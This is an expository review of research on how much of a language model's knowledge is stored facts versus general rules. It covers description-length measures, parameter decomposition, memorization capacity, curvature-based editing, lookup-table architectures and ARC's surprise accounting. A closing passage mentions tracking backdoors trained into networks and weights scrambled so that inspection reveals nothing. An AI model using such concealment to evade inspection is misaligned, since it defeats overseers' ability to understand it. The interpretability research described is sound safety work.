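where |P| is the program's length, P(X) is the probability it gives to the data X, and E takes the average over the data that might occur. They call the length of the best program epiplexity and the remaining term time-bounded entropy. Allowing more time can only shorten the total or leave it the same.

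The output of a secure random-number generator is provably almost all entropy for any observer with a realistic amount of time. Suppose the generator stretches a short random key to n bits, and no feasible test can distinguish its output from true randomness with an advantage of more than ε. The output's time-bounded entropy is then greater than n − 2 − nε, and its epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

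The theorem averages over keys, so it describes an observer who doesn't know which key produced the data. For a particular table, there is a short, fast program with the key written into it, but finding that program is difficult.

Someone explaining a network can examine its weights as well as its answers. If a network reproduced the million clubs from only 100,000 bits of weights, then by the counting argument its table would almost certainly not have come from a fair random draw. The network itself would be a short description of the table, but turning it into a rule that a person could use might still be very hard.

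To measure epiplexity in practice, Finzi and colleagues train neural networks on the data. Their simpler method adds up the prediction error during training, in bits, and subtracts the total error the network would have had at its final level of performance throughout. Suppose a network sees 1,000 answers, with an error of 4 bits on each of the first 200 and 1 bit on each of the other 800. Its total error is 1,600 bits. At its final level throughout, the total would have been 1,000 bits, so the estimated structure is 600 bits. The argument for separating structure from noise this way is heuristic. They also have a more rigorous method, which is harder to carry out but usually ranks datasets similarly.

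They find that a typical dataset contains orders of magnitude less structure than random information. This doesn't show how a trained model divides into procedures and facts. A fixed club table that comes up many times in the data would belong in the best program, as explained earlier, so epiplexity would count the stored facts as structure along with any rule.

### Dividing the weights

Another line of work applies description length to the weights themselves. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, θ. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, adjusts a set of components to meet three requirements. The components must sum to the original weights, so that θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C. For each input, the few components that contribute most to the output must reproduce it without the others.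 Each component must also be simple, meaning that it has low rank and involves few layers. The output of a rank-one matrix depends on only one direction in its input and always lies along one direction. The aim is to describe the machinery the network uses on each input as briefly as possible.

Their example of a stored fact is "The sky is blue". The network might store it across many neurons and several layers, but they argue that a single direction in the space of all weights would implement it. Changing the weights along that direction would change the output on inputs that use the fact, while removing the component would make no difference on other inputs. If this is right, a decomposition could isolate a fact's contribution even where no neuron or layer is dedicated to it.

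The method was tested on toy networks whose correct decomposition was already known, though none of them stored arbitrary facts. One network compresses 5 input features into 2 numbers and then reconstructs them, and a larger version compresses 40 into 10. The method found a component for each feature. The components' average cosine similarity to the true weights, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.998 in the small network and 0.996 in the large one. Their sizes were about 89 and 94 per cent of the correct values. Standard matrix factorizations give at most 2 components for the small network, so they could not have found all 5.

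Another toy network computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so neurons must contribute to several functions. The method again found a component for each function. When Braun and colleagues spread the 50 neurons over two layers, the method found components that spanned both layers, but more of them mixed two functions. The method was also sensitive to its settings, especially in the smallest network.

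*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced the fixed number of active components with random masks. The method splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents and gives each an importance g between 0 and 1 for the current input. It then sets each subcomponent's strength to g + (1 − g)r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 therefore stays at full strength, while the strength of one with importance 0 can vary from 0 to 1, and this variation should not change the network's output.

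### What happens to a stored fact

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tried the stochastic method on facts in the smallest GPT-2. They decomposed the model using two sentences it completes correctly, which say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf. The decomposition used 96 active subcomponents. In the first MLP layer, two subcomponents were specific to parts of Bryant's name and one to "Woods".

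Suppressing these directions in the original model made the correct sport much less likely and had little effect on other examples. For Kobe Bryant, Christensen and Smith had to suppress one direction for each name to get the largest effect. They think this is because "Kobe" alone suggests basketball. The suppression worked only from athlete to sport. The model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked to name golf's most famous athlete.

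These results suggest that the facts depend on very few directions, but they don't establish where the model stores the facts. Christensen and Smith acknowledge earlier evidence that researchers can edit a fact in a part of the network that doesn't store it. A decomposition based on two sentences also leaves most of the model unused, and training can add new computations there. Christensen and Smith added a loss to discourage this and checked the suppression on 100 synthetic examples. Even so, finding a direction that carries "golf" does not explain how the weights came to connect it with "Woods".

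*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a spurious decomposition that has a separate component for every training input. Each component reproduces the right output for its own input, and a leftover component makes the sum match the original weights. This decomposition would pass a test that only switched off all the supposedly unneeded components together, but it would be a giant lookup table that didn't explain how the network works.

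Their remedy is to require that the unneeded components can be switched off in any combination, or only partly. Suppose a network has a single weight of 2, which doubles its input, and is trained on the inputs 1, 2 and 3. A spurious decomposition gives each input its own component of 2 and adds a leftover of −4, so that the sum is 2. For input 3, its own component alone gives the correct answer, 6, but leaving the component for input 1 on as well gives 12. The decomposition fails because it has split a general procedure into entries that interfere with each other.

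A real list of stored facts can pass the same test. In the simplest network that Dugan and colleagues built, each athlete's club is stored in one weight that doesn't affect the answer for any other athlete. If each of these weights is a component, switching the others on or off doesn't change that athlete's answer. The requirement therefore allows a decomposition to present stored facts as a list, but prevents it from presenting a general rule that way. This safeguard differs from counting bits, and it depends on the network's weights as well as its answers.

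The division is less clean when facts share weights. Suppose 10,000 unused circuits each add 0.001 or −0.001 to an output at random. Together they typically contribute about 0.1, which may be harmless, but switching off only the negative ones leaves a contribution of about 5. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this problem and accept that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. When they evaluate a decomposition, they search for the most damaging combination but must use the same one for every text in a batch, so that the search can't exploit chance features of a single text.

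Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Of the 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 were in use, and on average 205 mattered at each position in the text. Keeping only the subcomponents with nonzero importance raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. Robustness was also limited. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. The researchers don't know how much robustness is needed to combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model.

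Rare facts may be hard to see in such a decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues count a subcomponent as in use only if its average importance exceeds one in a million. A subcomponent dedicated to a fact that comes up once in two million tokens could fall below this threshold.

### Bits of what?

The training objective in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* has five terms. Two keep the output unchanged under random and worst-case masks, one keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights, and one limits how many subcomponents matter at each position. The last penalizes subcomponents that matter often, by an amount that grows roughly as n log₂(1 + n) for a subcomponent that matters at n positions. If one subcomponent serves ten unrelated facts that each come up ten times, n is 100 and the penalty is about 666. Ten separate subcomponents, one for each fact, have a combined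 penalty of about 346. The penalty is therefore lower when each fact has its own subcomponent, while the masks prevent training from breaking up general procedures in the same way.

However, this approach does not count the bits in the residual table. When Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents into larger components, they count log₂ k bits each time an input uses one of k components, plus a term for that component's rank. They leave out the bits needed to list the components themselves, since the list is needed only once and becomes negligible over a large dataset. This is reasonable for a procedure that millions of inputs use, but for stored facts, the list of components is the residual table. If each of the 1,024 athletes had her own component, every use would add 10 bits plus the rank term, and the total would not include the 4,096 bits that specify the athletes' clubs.

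The components are also a bulky way to write down a fact. Each MLP matrix in this model has 768 rows and 3,072 columns, or the reverse, so a rank-one subcomponent consists of 3,840 numbers, while an athlete's club carries only 4 bits. Bushnaq and colleagues say that a short description of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, and that nobody has a general measure of how computationally simple a component is.

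Researchers disagree about whether the method works on larger models. In a forum post with the same title, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, report poor results from trying it on one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights. They showed a language model four texts on which a component was active and one text from another component, and asked it to find the odd one out. The language model was right 20 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. It was right 62 per cent of the time when the components came from their own method, which learns them together with features of the network's internal activity. They tested only one matrix and were comparing the method with their own, so the result doesn't settle how well a carefully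 tuned decomposition of the whole model would do.

Cao and colleagues argue that the weights alone do not determine a decomposition, because a matrix can usually be decomposed in many ways. Their method has worked on individual matrices in models as large as Qwen-3-8B. But they left out the requirement that unneeded components can be switched off independently, because including it gave mixed or worse results. With 36,864 components and 2 billion training tokens, the method cannot give every input its own component. It could still split a general procedure into many special cases, and its training objective does not directly test for that.

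## How much of a language model is stored data, and can that part be separated?

The toy network's residual table holds 4,096 bits, but a real language model's table is much harder to measure. The model learns from text that mixes facts with grammar and arithmetic, so anyone measuring its stored data must first separate what it memorized from what it could derive.

The usual test for memorization gives a model the start of a training passage and checks whether the model continues it word for word. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object that a model can pass without having memorized anything. If it correctly completes "What is 2^100?", it may have memorized the answer in training or calculated it. They instead measure memorization in bits. As in a two-part code, a text takes fewer bits to write down when the model gives it a higher probability,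 as it does for text it has memorized.

They define a model's unintended memorization of a text x as

H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂),

where θ̂ is the model under study, θ is a reference model that represents general knowledge of such texts, and H is the length of the shortest description of x for someone who has the models listed after the bar. Suppose the reference model needs 100 bits for a sentence and the model under study needs 60. The second model then holds 40 bits about that sentence beyond general knowledge. If it needs 110 bits, the saving is zero, because one can always use the reference model instead. Everything else the model has learned about the text counts as generalization.

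### Filling a model with random data

Random data contains no patterns that a model could generalize. Morris and colleagues trained small transformers with GPT-2's architecture on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each sequence carries 704 bits. The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters (weights).

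Models with enough capacity memorized the small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total number of bits memorized stopped rising at a level that depended on model size. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, the content of about 36,000 sequences, or about 3.65 bits per parameter. Across all the models, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could hold 450 megabytes. Its weights would take up 2 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so less than a quarter of that space would be usable for storage. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision to 32 bits per weight, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds on what the networks could hold, since training may not find the best weights. The billion-parameter estimate is also extrapolated from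 much smaller models.

Other experiments give lower figures. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the same approach to two-layer transformers and found about 0.785 bits per parameter, or 98 megabytes for a billion-parameter model. Their networks read four tokens, such as "a / b =", and learn a random answer. Only the answer counts towards the total, and it carries about 7 bits because there are 115 possible tokens. In the other experiment, every token of a 64-token sequence counts. Song and Ye's networks also have to use some of their weights to tell the inputs apart, which adds nothing to the total. The two groups used different network shapes and training procedures as well. These differences probably explain the gap, but the two experiments can't show how much each contributes.

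*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li that a language model stores 2 bits per parameter when each synthetic fact appears 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each appears 100 times. The amount of training also affects the results in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), which measures adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a trained model. One adapter held 2.00 bits per parameter. For several other models, the measurement on the largest dataset was zero, because the training budget ran out before the adapter had learned any sequence well enough to count. A figure in bits per parameter therefore depends on the kind of data and the training procedure as well as the network.

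### What happens on real text

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with passages from web pages, after removing duplicates. Unintended memorization at first grew with the training set, as it had with random data. Once the set contained more bits than the model could hold, memorization fell and the model began to predict unseen text better. They suggest that a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to share information between passages, which leads it to generalize.

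Models trained on very small datasets could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. Models trained on the largest datasets completed training passages about as often as unseen passages, so they succeeded because the text was predictable. These models still memorized some passages, but unevenly. One with 20 million parameters, trained on mostly English text, memorized the passages with the rarest words best and could reproduce one Japanese passage from a single token.

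Companies train language models on far more text than the models could store. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 of the size of its training text. They predict that for models trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, the standard test based on prediction error cannot distinguish an average training passage from an unseen one.

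### From capacity to the size of the table

A model trained on random data can use all of its weights for storage, but a deployed model's weights also hold grammar, arithmetic and everything else the model can do. The 450 megabytes are therefore a rough ceiling on the residual table of a billion-parameter model, and the actual table could be much smaller.

A network does not always store a table that it has room for. Song and Ye also trained their transformers on division modulo a prime, a kind of clock arithmetic in which a short rule gives every answer. For the prime 113, listing the training answers would take about 43,000 bits, or about 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits per parameter. Networks with more than enough capacity to memorize the answers often learned the rule without a separate memorization stage. Memorization consistently came first only in larger networks. Song and Ye link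 this to larger networks memorizing the same data faster.

Unintended memorization also differs from the size of the residual table. Suppose the reference model was trained on enough text about American politics to continue "Barack" with "Obama" almost every time. A second model that does the same saves almost no bits over the reference, so the definition counts the association as generalization. But no rule produces the surname, so an explanation of either model would still have to list it. A good reference model predicts the facts that many texts repeat, so a model could have almost no unintended memorization and a very large residual table.

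The size of the table in any deployed model is still an open question. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives one indication of how many facts there are to store. It cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a public database, after 100 passes through the data.

### Why training keeps stored facts

Better training would not remove the stored part, because some tasks cannot be done accurately without it. Vitaly Feldman argued this theoretically in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) for data with a long tail of rare cases. Suppose a tenth of the toy network's questions concern athletes who each appeared only once in its training data. If the network discards facts that appeared only once, it can only guess among 16 clubs for these athletes, and it loses about 9 percentage points of accuracy. There is also no way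 to tell during training which rare examples will matter later, so the network has to store the useless ones too.

*When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown et al., 2021) went further and proved that, for certain tasks, any sufficiently accurate model must retain a large amount of information about its training examples, even information irrelevant to the task. Both results concern simplified learning problems and don't determine how many facts a language model needs. But they give a reason to expect that an accurate model will always have a residual table, so the practical question is whether that table can be separated from the rest of the model.

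### Removing the weights that few inputs use

Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried to separate stored data from the rest of the model in models that had already been trained. Its method, described in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025), relies on the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises when the model's weights move in a given direction.

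Earlier research found high curvature around individual memorized examples, since even a slight change to the relevant weights destroys an exact memory. Averaging over many examples reverses the pattern. Suppose one direction in the weights matters for only one example out of 1,000, with a curvature of 100, and another matters for all 1,000, with a curvature of 1. Their averages are 0.1 and 1, so the shared direction has the higher average curvature. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* describes memorized content and other rarely used patterns as lying in the directions with low average curvature.

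Computing the curvature exactly is impossible for a large model, so Merullo and colleagues approximate it. They run about 20 million tokens through the model and measure, for each weight matrix, how strongly each input direction is active and how strongly each output direction affects the loss. Each pairing of an input direction with an output direction defines a component of the matrix, and the product of their strengths estimates the component's curvature. They keep the components with the highest products until those products make up a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero. For example, if the input strengths are 3 and 1 and the output strengths are 4 and 1, the products are 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. The first component alone makes up 60 per cent of the total, so if that were the chosen share, they would keep only that component.

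They applied this 60 per cent threshold to two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. The ranking needs no list of memorized texts, although they did use some known examples to choose which layers to edit. The edit affected abilities very unevenly:

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorized training text | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3 |
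| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66 |
| Facts about less popular subjects (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74 |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83 |
| Trivia with a source text supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95 |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106 |

Goodfire's edit reduced exact recall from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent on historical quotations that were not used to choose it. A competing method that learns from a list of texts to forget left 60 per cent of these quotations intact. But a much simpler edit, which ranks components by their size in the matrix and ignores curvature, did almost as well as Goodfire's, leaving 17.5 per cent. The results therefore support removing minor components of some kind more strongly than they support using curvature to choose them. Curvature had a clearer advantage in a smaller model with a billion parameters, where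 Goodfire's edit left 27.7 per cent and the simpler edit left 39.6 per cent.

The arithmetic result shows a limit to using the method to find stored facts. Addition follows a short rule, but the edit damaged it more than factual recall. In one problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before, wrote down 20 + 80 + 160, and gave 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues consider two explanations. The model may have memorized many sums, or it may calculate with precise machinery that few other tasks use. Curvature can't distinguish between these explanations, because it measures how widely the model uses a direction, not whether a rule could replace what is stored there.

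The edit reduced accuracy most on rarer kinds of facts. Accuracy on companies and their chief executives fell by 78 per cent, while accuracy on countries and their largest cities barely changed. The model can evidently recall a fact that many texts repeat by using directions that the edit preserves, even though that fact is no more derivable than a rare one.

Merullo and colleagues achieved the cleanest separation in an image classifier. They had given random labels to a tenth of its training images, so they knew exactly which answers it had to memorize. After the edit, the share of these images that the classifier gave their random label fell from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent, and the share it gave their true label rose from 10.5 to 66.5 per cent. Accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent.

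Even there, nobody can read the removed part entry by entry. Each component consists of two lists of numbers, not a name and an answer, and it can slightly affect many inputs. Parameter decomposition has a similar difficulty, although Goodfire's method doesn't even aim for one component per fact. Most of the language model's factual knowledge also survived, in the directions that the edit spared or in the layers it didn't touch. The edited model kept 74 to 86 per cent of its scores on questions answered from memory. Merullo and colleagues also warn that the memorized text may resurface with further training.

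### A lookup table inside the model

Another approach is to give the model a separate place for stored data before training begins. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe such a component, Engram, developed at the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University. They argue that an ordinary transformer wastes several layers on recognising fixed phrases, such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", that it could look up instead.

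At each position in the text, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capitalization. Eight fixed formulas (hash functions) turn each of these phrases into row numbers in large tables. Each row is a list of numbers learned in training, and Engram joins the selected rows into one long list. A gate then compares this list with the model's current state and multiplies the list by a number between 0 and 1, so a phrase that doesn't fit the context contributes little. Engram adds the result to the model's state, which passes to the rest of the network.

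Cheng and colleagues trained a model with 26.7 billion parameters, 5.7 billion of them in the tables, and compared it with a model of the same total size without tables. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small MLPs and run only a few of them for each token. The model with tables scored 50.7 per cent on TriviaQA, compared with 48.8 for the other model, and 55.9 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 50.9. The larger gain in reasoning fits their claim that the tables free early layers for other work.

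Cheng and colleagues then switched off Engram's tables in the finished model. The model kept only 29 to 44 per cent of its scores on factual tests, but 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension, where the text supplies the answer. They conclude that Engram is the model's main store of factual knowledge.

That conclusion seems too strong. The rest of the network had learned to work with the tables, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that removing them afterwards creates a mismatch with training. The tables might help the model recognise "Alexander the Great" as one person, while later layers store what it knows about him. Switching off the tables would then block access to facts that remain in the network. The 29 to 44 per cent therefore measures how well the network answers without the tables, and may greatly understate how much it stores.

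The tables can be read entry by entry only in a limited sense. The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so anyone can work out which rows a phrase uses. But the meaning of the numbers in a row depends on the rest of the network, and different phrases share rows. After similar tokens are merged, the vocabulary has nearly 100,000 entries, which allows nearly 10 billion two-token phrases, more than the tables have parameters. Two phrases are unlikely to share all eight of their rows, so the model can usually distinguish them, but editing one row to change a fact may affect many other phrases.

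DeepSeek has since used Engram in a released model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters in the tables and 552 billion outside them. If the estimate of 2 bits per parameter held at this scale, the parameters outside the tables could store about 138 gigabytes, and nothing in the design prevents them from storing facts.

Design details also affect how easily an analyst can trace a fact. In the original version, a further step blends the result at each position with those from 3, 6 and 9 tokens earlier. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that DeepSeek removed this step, while a model from Qwen, Alibaba's AI group, kept it. In DeepSeek's version, the tables' contribution at each position therefore comes only from the phrases that end there, scaled by the gate.

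### Facts in an external database

A more radical design moves facts out of the network. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) uses a small language model to mark facts about particular people, places and things in the training text. These facts go into a database as triples of subject, relation and value, such as "Michael Jordan, sport, basketball". The main model learns to query the database when it needs a value. Training masks the looked-up values, so the model gets little benefit from memorizing them.

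Here the residual table is a human-readable file, so an analyst can count, correct, or delete its entries without looking at any weights. An explanation of the model could take the file as given and focus on the much more general claim that the model queries the file for the right entry and uses the result.

The weights still hold some stored facts. They have to link "His Airness" to Michael Jordan before the model can look him up, and they have to store irregular plurals and fixed phrases, which don't fit naturally into triples about particular people and things. They may also store any fact that the marking process missed. The limited-memory model predicted text better during training than an ordinary one, which suggests that moving facts out of the weights makes learning more efficient but doesn't show how many facts remain in them.

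*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written queries with lists of numbers, which lets the model look up information that doesn't fit a fixed set of relations. With only 360 million parameters, the model performs about as well as GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its weights could hold at most about 160 megabytes, so its score probably depends much more on the database than on facts in the weights. However, analysts can no longer read a query to see which fact the model was looking up.

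Disconnecting the database and asking the questions again would be one way to test how much factual information such a model still stores in its weights. As with Engram, a wrong answer would be ambiguous, since a model that has always relied on a lookup may be unable to use a fact stored in its weights. Changing an entry would be more informative. If the database listed Michael Jordan's sport as tennis and the model still answered "basketball", the weights would contain a second copy of the fact, and an explanation based on the database alone would be wrong about this answer.

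## When does surprise accounting accept a lookup table as an explanation?

A complete, readable table of facts, such as the database that a limited-memory model consults, can still be a poor explanation, because a short rule might give the same answers. In June 2024 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a way to score explanations that includes a criterion for when a table is acceptable.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, says ARC had a reputation for being unusually theoretical for an AI safety group. ARC uses the term "heuristic explanations" for arguments that assume no structure beyond what someone has pointed out.

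ARC illustrates this with a network that recognizes images. One neuron responds to curves and feeds a later neuron that also responds to curves. An analyst who reads the weights between them will conclude that the first neuron helps activate the second. To prove it, she would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the signal. In a heuristic explanation, she assumes there is no such neuron and has to revise the explanation if someone finds one.

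### Counting surprise

Explanations that don't have to prove anything need some other standard, or any plausible story would do. ARC's standard is how surprising the network's behaviour is once we have the explanation. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so ten heads in a row from a fair coin carry 10. The score of an explanation is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

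The first term counts the things about the network that had to turn out a particular way for the explanation to apply. If the explanation relies on a weight being positive, and the weight could just as easily have been negative, that adds 1 bit. Anything that follows from what we have already counted adds nothing. The second term measures how unlikely the behaviour would still seem to someone who knew only the explanation. Both terms are in bits, so we can add them, as in a two-part code.

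### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate swaps TRUE and FALSE. In the top half, seven AND and OR gates combine the eight inputs into one value, with NOT gates on some of the wires. The bottom half combines the same inputs in the same layout but with different gates, and a final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values.

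Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 0 + 256 = 256 bits.

Suppose we notice that the final gate is an OR. It could have been an AND, so this adds 1 bit to the explanation. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times out of four, so each output now carries log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The total falls to 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 bits.

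Next we compare the NOT gates in the two halves, which have 15 pairs of corresponding wires. In the eight pairs where the inputs enter, exactly one of the two wires has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both wires have one or neither does. Recording this takes one bit per pair, which brings the explanation to 16 bits. Where the inputs enter, corresponding wires always carry opposite values, so their correlation is −1. If two corresponding gates are of different kinds, their outputs are also opposite, and if they are of the same kind, the correlation disappears on average. We don't yet know which gates differ, so the correlation halves at each of three layers and reaches −0.125 at the final gate. Values that tend to disagree are less often both FALSE, so the chance of TRUE rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. The total is now 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 bits.

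Finally, we notice that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, so the explanation grows to 23 bits. "Not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", and with the NOT gates arranged as they are, the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of them is always TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE. No surprise remains, so the total is also 23 bits.

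The pattern of NOT gates lowered the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the final step depends on it. An analyst who stopped when a new pattern barely lowered the total would have ended at 107 bits.

She could also run all 256 inputs and list the results. Each check could have come out either way, so the total would be 256 + 0 bits, the same as with no explanation. The sentence "It always outputs TRUE" is short, but stating it without deriving it from the gates doesn't lower the total.

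### The rule for memorized facts

ARC applies the same standard to facts that a network has memorized. An explanation that uses how the network generalizes may have less total surprise than a lookup table, which would make it the better explanation. If no explanation has less total surprise than the table, the table is "good enough".

In the toy network with 1,024 randomly drawn clubs, each right answer carries 4 bits of surprise before we know anything about the network. With no explanation, the total is therefore 0 bits for the explanation plus 4,096 bits for the answers. With the full table as the explanation, it is 4,096 + 0 bits, and with half the table, 2,048 + 2,048. The total is the same in all three cases, so by this measure the table is neither better nor worse than no explanation.

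Surprise is always relative to a reference class, the collection of networks that we might have been given. If we choose this class before seeing the table, then for nearly all random tables, no explanation beats the plain table by more than 10 bits. We can show this by adapting the earlier counting argument. If an explanation's total is *s* bits, at least a fraction 2^−*s* of the networks in the class give exactly this table of answers. Each network gives only one table, so at most 2^*s* tables can have a total of *s* bits or less. At most 2^4,086 of the 2^4,096 possible tables, or one in 1,024, can therefore have a total of 4,086 bits or less.

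The table can even take fewer bits than a correct account of how the network stores it. One of the hand-built networks described earlier stores each athlete's club in its own weight. To explain the answers from the weights, an analyst would check that all 1,024 of these weights hold the right numbers, which adds 4 bits per weight if 16 values are equally likely. She would also have to check that the network's gates read out the right weight for each athlete, which would bring her total above 4,096 bits. If the only thing to explain is 1,024 right answers, understanding the mechanism earns no credit under surprise accounting. The extra bits might be worthwhile if she also wanted to explain why the network gives the right club when the input is slightly distorted.

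In the league where a 500-bit rule gives the right club for all but 64 athletes, the lookup table still scores 4,096 bits. An analyst who finds the rule in the network can explain the same answers in 1,091 bits, so the table is not good enough here. An analyst who hasn't found the rule can't tell from the table's score which league she is studying, because the score is 4,096 bits in both.

### When to stop looking

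ARC proposes comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimization, meaning selection, that went into the network. Someone who generates 1,024 random circuits and keeps the best one has applied 10 bits of selection, and can expect to find a property that one circuit in 1,024 has by chance. If the circuit they keep has a property that seems to carry 256 bits of surprise, 10 bits of selection can't account for it, so the property must have an explanation with less total surprise. If the total surprise equals the amount of selection, the selection accounts for all of the surprise, and there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

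We know how much selection went into the Boolean circuit because ARC described how it was built. Its designer chose the gates of the top half at random, copied this half in negated form to make the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR gate. This involved 23 binary choices, so the 23-bit explanation leaves no further structure to find, unless the random half happens to contain a pattern.

For the athletes, comparing the table's score with the amount of selection in training shows whether the table is irreducible or misses structure. With random clubs, training had to find weights that give 1,024 correct answers, each with a 1/16 chance of being right by luck. That takes about 4,096 bits of selection, which matches the table's score. In the league with the rule, suppose the network learned the rule and the 64 exceptions, and that selecting such a network took about 1,091 bits. The table's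 score is then 3,005 bits too high. From this gap, an analyst could tell that the table missed structure, and roughly how much, without knowing the rule.

She might still be unable to find it. If someone built a network that runs the secret cipher used to generate the league's million clubs, a few thousand bits of selection could have produced the network, but an analyst who had only the clubs would still be left with the 4.2-million-bit table. ARC accepts this kind of limit. If its circuit had computed a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its inputs, ARC would not expect to do better than treating the outputs as random.

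In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He thinks there is a less than even chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. If it is much harder, analysts could often know that a better explanation than the lookup table exists but be unable to find it.

### How many bits of optimization went into a large model?

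The comparison requires the number of bits of selection that training applied to the network, which nobody can simply look up. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks released in January 2026 with an account of ARC's attempts to explain them, gives an upper bound, which is the number of bits the network's weights take up.

This bound can reject some tables. Suppose the toy network that compares pairs of athletes has 50,000 bits of weights. A list of its 523,776 yes-or-no answers would take about 177,000 bits even in an efficient code, so the bound rejects the list. But a table of 4,096 bits is well below the bound, so the bound can't reject it even if a rule could replace it. The same problem arises for any facts a model has memorized, since a table of those facts has to fit in the weights. At 16 bits per weight, a billion-parameter model has 16 billion bits of weights, while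 the experiments with random data suggest that it could memorize about 3.6 billion bits. The bound would therefore never reject a table of memorized facts, even those the model could have derived from a rule.

In principle, we could measure selection directly by drawing random weights and counting how often they do as well as the trained network. But if only one draw in 2^4,096 succeeds, we will never see a success.

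We could also count the bits in the training program, random seed and data, which together determine the final weights. For the random clubs, the data contribute 4,096 bits and a short program adds little, so this bound is much tighter than 50,000. But in the league with the rule, the data also take 4,096 bits unless someone has already found the rule. The bound is then too high for us to detect the lazy table, which was the purpose of the bound.

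"Bits of optimization" has no single obvious meaning for a trained network, because different ways of counting them can give very different totals. In a June 2026 account of the research, a member of ARC points out that a short program and a random seed determine everything about AlphaZero, a network that mastered board games without a training set. Counting the bits in that recipe gives a very small total, but counting by how rarely random weights would play well must give a very large one. The same account suggests describing such a network by a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run, so that an analyst can use the description without repeating the whole training run.

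ARC hopes to get around part of the problem by building the explanation while the network trains. The explanation would start generic, with adjustable parameters that gradient descent would tune to reduce the total surprise. One reason for doing this is to track how training shaped the network, including any backdoor (a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into it). Another reason, given in the June 2026 account, is that the finished weights may not reveal the algorithm behind them. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from the finished code except what outputs it gives. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, an analyst who saw only the finished network could do no better than a lookup table, even if a short algorithm lay behind it.

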